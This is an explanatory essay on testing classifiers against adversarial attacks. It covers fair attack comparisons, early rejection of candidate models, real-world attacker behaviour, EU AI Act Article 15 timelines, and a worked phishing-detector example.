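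A developer can claim that one model beats another under a stated attack only if both were tested on the same inputs and under the same limits, and the lead is larger than the sampling error. Suya and colleagues found unequal conditions in papers that compared attacks, some of which gave their own new attack more information than the older ones. One paper's claim no longer held once they let the older attack use substitute models. A comparison of classifiers can go wrong in the same way if, for example, the attacker sees one model's scores but only the other's labels. Even under equal conditions, the claim covers only the stated attack, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

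To claim that a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs a threat model that matches how people will use and attack the system, a limit on acceptable errors set before the test, and a serious attempt to break the complete system. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence works only if no attack can get past it, and a test can run only some attacks.

Suppose a developer decides to release a model only if its true robust accuracy is at least 60%. If an attack leaves 55% accuracy, the model misses the threshold, because the true figure can't be higher than 55%. If the attack leaves 65%, the developer still doesn't know whether the model meets the threshold, because the true figure could be 64% or 20%. A certificate of 60% would prove that it does, but only for the changes the certificate covers. The developer still wouldn't know how much harm the remaining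 errors could do, or whether attackers will keep to those changes.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. They say that an attack that exceeds this limit, and so falls outside the threat model, doesn't refute the claim but may show that the defence has limited use in practice. If real attackers can make the larger change, the developer has a reason not to release the model.

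Testing is worthwhile even though it can't prove safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) argues that testing before release can close off many routes of attack, so that an attack may take more effort or skill than likely attackers can manage. NIST adds that organisations may also need other safeguards. For a phishing detector, these could include human review of uncertain cases and a quick way to withdraw the model.

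### Rejecting a candidate early

Developers who already have a good model may want to test many possible replacements, but a full attack on each one takes a lot of queries. Scionis and colleagues propose a way to reject some candidates early. The tester first runs the full attack on the current model, using up to 12,000 queries per image, and then runs a shorter attack on each candidate, using 4,000 queries per image. If a candidate's robustness curve is already below the current model's everywhere, the tester drops that candidate. On 1,000 images, each early rejection saves up to eight million queries.

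The example compares two CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm, the incumbent C6 and the candidate C9. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, C9's accuracy was 36.0% after the low-compute attack, while C6's was 66.7% after the full attack. C9's accuracy was also lower at every other budget.

More searching can't improve C9's result, because the attack records the smallest successful change it has found for each image and replaces it only if it finds a smaller one. The full attack also includes everything in the smaller attack, so C9's accuracy curve can only fall or stay where it is. Its accuracy at 8/255 was still 36.0% after 12,000 queries.

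The tester can use the rule to reject a candidate but not to approve one, because a high score after an attack with few queries may fall as the attack continues. If the two curves are close or cross, the tester continues the same run with more queries.

The rule proves that C9 would score below C6 in the full test. It doesn't prove that C9 is less robust, because C6's score is an upper bound too:

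$$\text{true accuracy of C9} \le 36.0\% < 66.7\% \ge \text{true accuracy of C6}$$

If the attack missed most of C6's errors, C6's true robust accuracy might be 25% while C9's was 35%. The tester would then have dropped the better model. For this to happen, C6's score would have to be inflated by more than 30 points. That seems unlikely for an adversarially trained network, but PixelDefend's original score was inflated by at least 65 points.

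If the incumbent's accuracy under attack is overestimated, testers can keep rejecting better candidates, because every later candidate has to beat the incumbent's score. Testers should therefore run an adaptive attack on the incumbent before using it as the standard, and attack it again when a relevant new method appears. If the incumbent has certificates, a safer rule is to drop a candidate only if the candidate's accuracy under attack is below the incumbent's certified accuracy.

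Rejecting a candidate after testing it under only one norm can also be a mistake. Under the standard ℓ1 budget, the full attack left C9 with 40.3% accuracy and C6 with 7.8%. A developer who dropped C9 after the ℓ∞ test would have lost the model that was much better against ℓ1 attacks. The tester should apply the rule under each relevant threat model, and drop a candidate only if it loses under all of them or fails a requirement that the developer won't relax.

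### Do real attackers use small changes?

Some researchers object that norm-limited attacks are unlike anything real attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues make this objection in their 2023 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". NIST summarises their study of a commercial phishing detector, which examines images of web pages and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image, rather than optimization.

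This is good evidence that simple methods are in use, but weaker evidence that nobody uses optimization. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an optimized attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would not have reached the analysts.

Attacks on face recognition also involve changes that no small perturbation budget would cover. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures and videos of somebody else, to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

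For malware and email, the evidence comes mainly from researchers. NIST lists successful attacks on Cylance's malware detector, a Palo Alto Networks detector of malware traffic and Proofpoint's email protection. In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it to get past the real system. These cases show that commercial products are vulnerable to methods from the research literature, but NIST describes them as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks by criminals.

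Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests partly by distinguishing the reasons for testing. The objection that these tests are unrealistic applies mainly when the goal is to stop a real attacker, and less when it is to find worst-case failures or measure how far machines still are from human abilities. They doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, but worst-case tests of such cars are still useful.

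Their other argument, that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, is convincing when attackers control the input values directly, as they do when they upload an image. It is less convincing for malware and network traffic, where the changed values may not correspond to any working program or valid connection. A detector could therefore fail such a test and still stop real attackers. NIST cites two papers on network security which found that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produced examples that could not exist in practice.

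For a security classifier, the release decision should therefore depend mainly on tests that follow the constraints real attackers face. Someone testing a phishing detector could search for the crop, mask or blur that most reduces detection while leaving the page convincing to a victim. Norm-bounded tests can supplement this by revealing fragile models. Past attacks are only a starting point because attackers have little reason to use anything harder than what already works. If a new detector defeats cropping and blurring, they may turn to optimization.

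### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them.

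Researchers often use "robustness" both for resistance to attacks and for reliability under ordinary faults and changing conditions. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data. Attacked accuracy is mainly evidence about paragraph 5, so a developer also needs tests of ordinary faults and changing conditions for paragraph 4.

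Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness. Developers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state accuracy under attack.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. These are the new dates:

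| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the laws in Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

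Products under Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery, are largely outside these rules. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission may limit the Article 15 duties for some products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

NIST's March 2025 report covers testing in more detail, but NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary. It calls for strong adaptive attacks on any new defence and asks the defence's designers to try to break it themselves. It also warns that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because their assumptions and methods differ.

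NIST recommends measuring robustness together with qualities such as accuracy and fairness, and plotting the results to show the tradeoffs. If one model is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, the choice is easy. Otherwise the developer has to decide which measures matter most. NIST says it deliberately leaves open how organisations should make such decisions.

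### A choice between two phishing detectors

Suppose a company is choosing between two classifiers, A and B, that detect phishing pages from screenshots. Each day, the chosen classifier will screen 1,000 phishing pages and 100,000 harmless ones. The testers use two threat models. In one, attackers can make simple edits, such as cropping or blurring. In the other, they can change every pixel by up to 4/255. The testers attack only the phishing pages. They first run the same attacks on both classifiers, then adapt the attacks to each one.

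| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (half phishing, half harmless) | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Phishing pages caught, no attack | 97% | 96% |
| False alarms on harmless pages | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Caught after simple edits, common attack | 58% | 72% |
| Caught after simple edits, adaptive attack | 55% | 70% |
| Caught after pixel changes, common attack | 70% | 50% |
| Caught after pixel changes, adaptive attack | 54% | 48% |

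Classifier A rounds pixel values before it classifies a page, which makes the common attack's gradients useless. The adaptive attack uses a smooth substitute for the rounding, which reduces A's lead under pixel changes from 20 points to 6.

A is better on everything except simple edits, where B is far ahead. The company can weigh these results by estimating how many phishing pages of each kind it will receive. Suppose it expects 800 unaltered pages, 150 with simple edits and 50 with pixel changes. Using the adaptive results, it would expect to miss

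$$\text{A: } 800 \times 3\% + 150 \times 45\% + 50 \times 46\% = 114.5$$

$$\text{B: } 800 \times 4\% + 150 \times 30\% + 50 \times 52\% = 103$$

B misses 11.5 fewer phishing pages a day but raises 400 false alarms instead of 200. If the company considers one missed phishing page as bad as 20 false alarms, the 200 extra false alarms count as much as 10 missed pages, so B is still slightly better.

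The next table shows results for different mixes of attacks, with 800 pages left unaltered each time. The company chooses B if B misses at least ten fewer pages than A. A negative number means that B misses more pages than A.

| Simple edits / pixel changes | Fewer misses with B, common attack | Choice | Fewer misses with B, adaptive attack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 20 | B | 22 | B |
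| 150 / 50 | 3 | A | 11.5 | B |
| 100 / 100 | −14 | A | 1 | A |
| 0 / 200 | −48 | A | −20 | A |

With the adaptive results, B is the better choice if pixel changes make up less than about 29% of the attacks. With the common attack, the limit would have been about 15%, so the company would have chosen the wrong classifier for the mix in the second row.

Other assumptions matter as much as the mix. If the company considers a missed page only as bad as nine false alarms, A is the better choice for every mix in the table. A is also better if attackers alter fewer than one in eight phishing pages, even if they use only simple edits. The calculation also assumes that attackers search as hard as the testers did. An attacker who crops a page without testing the result will fail more often.

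The company should also check how many undiscovered errors would change the decision. If all 200 attacks are simple edits, B is ahead by 22 pages and needs a lead of ten. A would become the better choice if a stronger attack lowered B's accuracy after simple edits by more than six points without affecting A, so the testers can use any remaining time to look for such an attack.

A company that can't predict the mix might compare each classifier's lowest attacked accuracy instead. A then wins, 54% to 48%. This needs no forecast, but it leaves out A's much worse results against simple edits, the kind of attack that Apruzzese and colleagues found in use.

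The comparison doesn't show that either classifier is good enough to release. With 150 simple edits and 50 pixel changes, B would miss 103 of 1,000 phishing pages. If the company set a limit of 80 misses before the test, it should release neither model without further safeguards. If the limit was 120, B has met it so far, but a stronger attack could still raise its misses above 120.

### What the test report should disclose

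Other people can check a decision like this only if the company's test report includes:

- the exact version of each system, including any cleaning steps, detectors and thresholds;
- the threat models, with the reasons for each limit and any realistic attacks left out;
- the source and number of test inputs, and how people checked the labels of altered ones;
- ordinary accuracy, false alarms and attacked accuracy for each threat model, with margins of error;
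- the code, settings, steps and queries for each attack, and the hours spent on each model;
- the adaptive attacks that testers tried, including those that failed, and the results of checks for a faulty attack;
- the result for each input, so that others can make paired comparisons and combine attacks;
- the weights and acceptable limits, when the company set them, and which changes would reverse the decision;
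- known weaknesses that remain, the safeguards against them, and the events that would lead to a new test.

Publishing all of this could help attackers, so the company might give unrepaired adversarial examples only to an auditor. But it shouldn't rely on keeping the defence itself secret. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers must not be able to work out a secret by querying the system. Their example is a defence that adds the same secret numbers to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Querying can also reveal classifier A's rounding step, since someone who can see the scores could change a pixel slightly and notice that the scores stay exactly the same.
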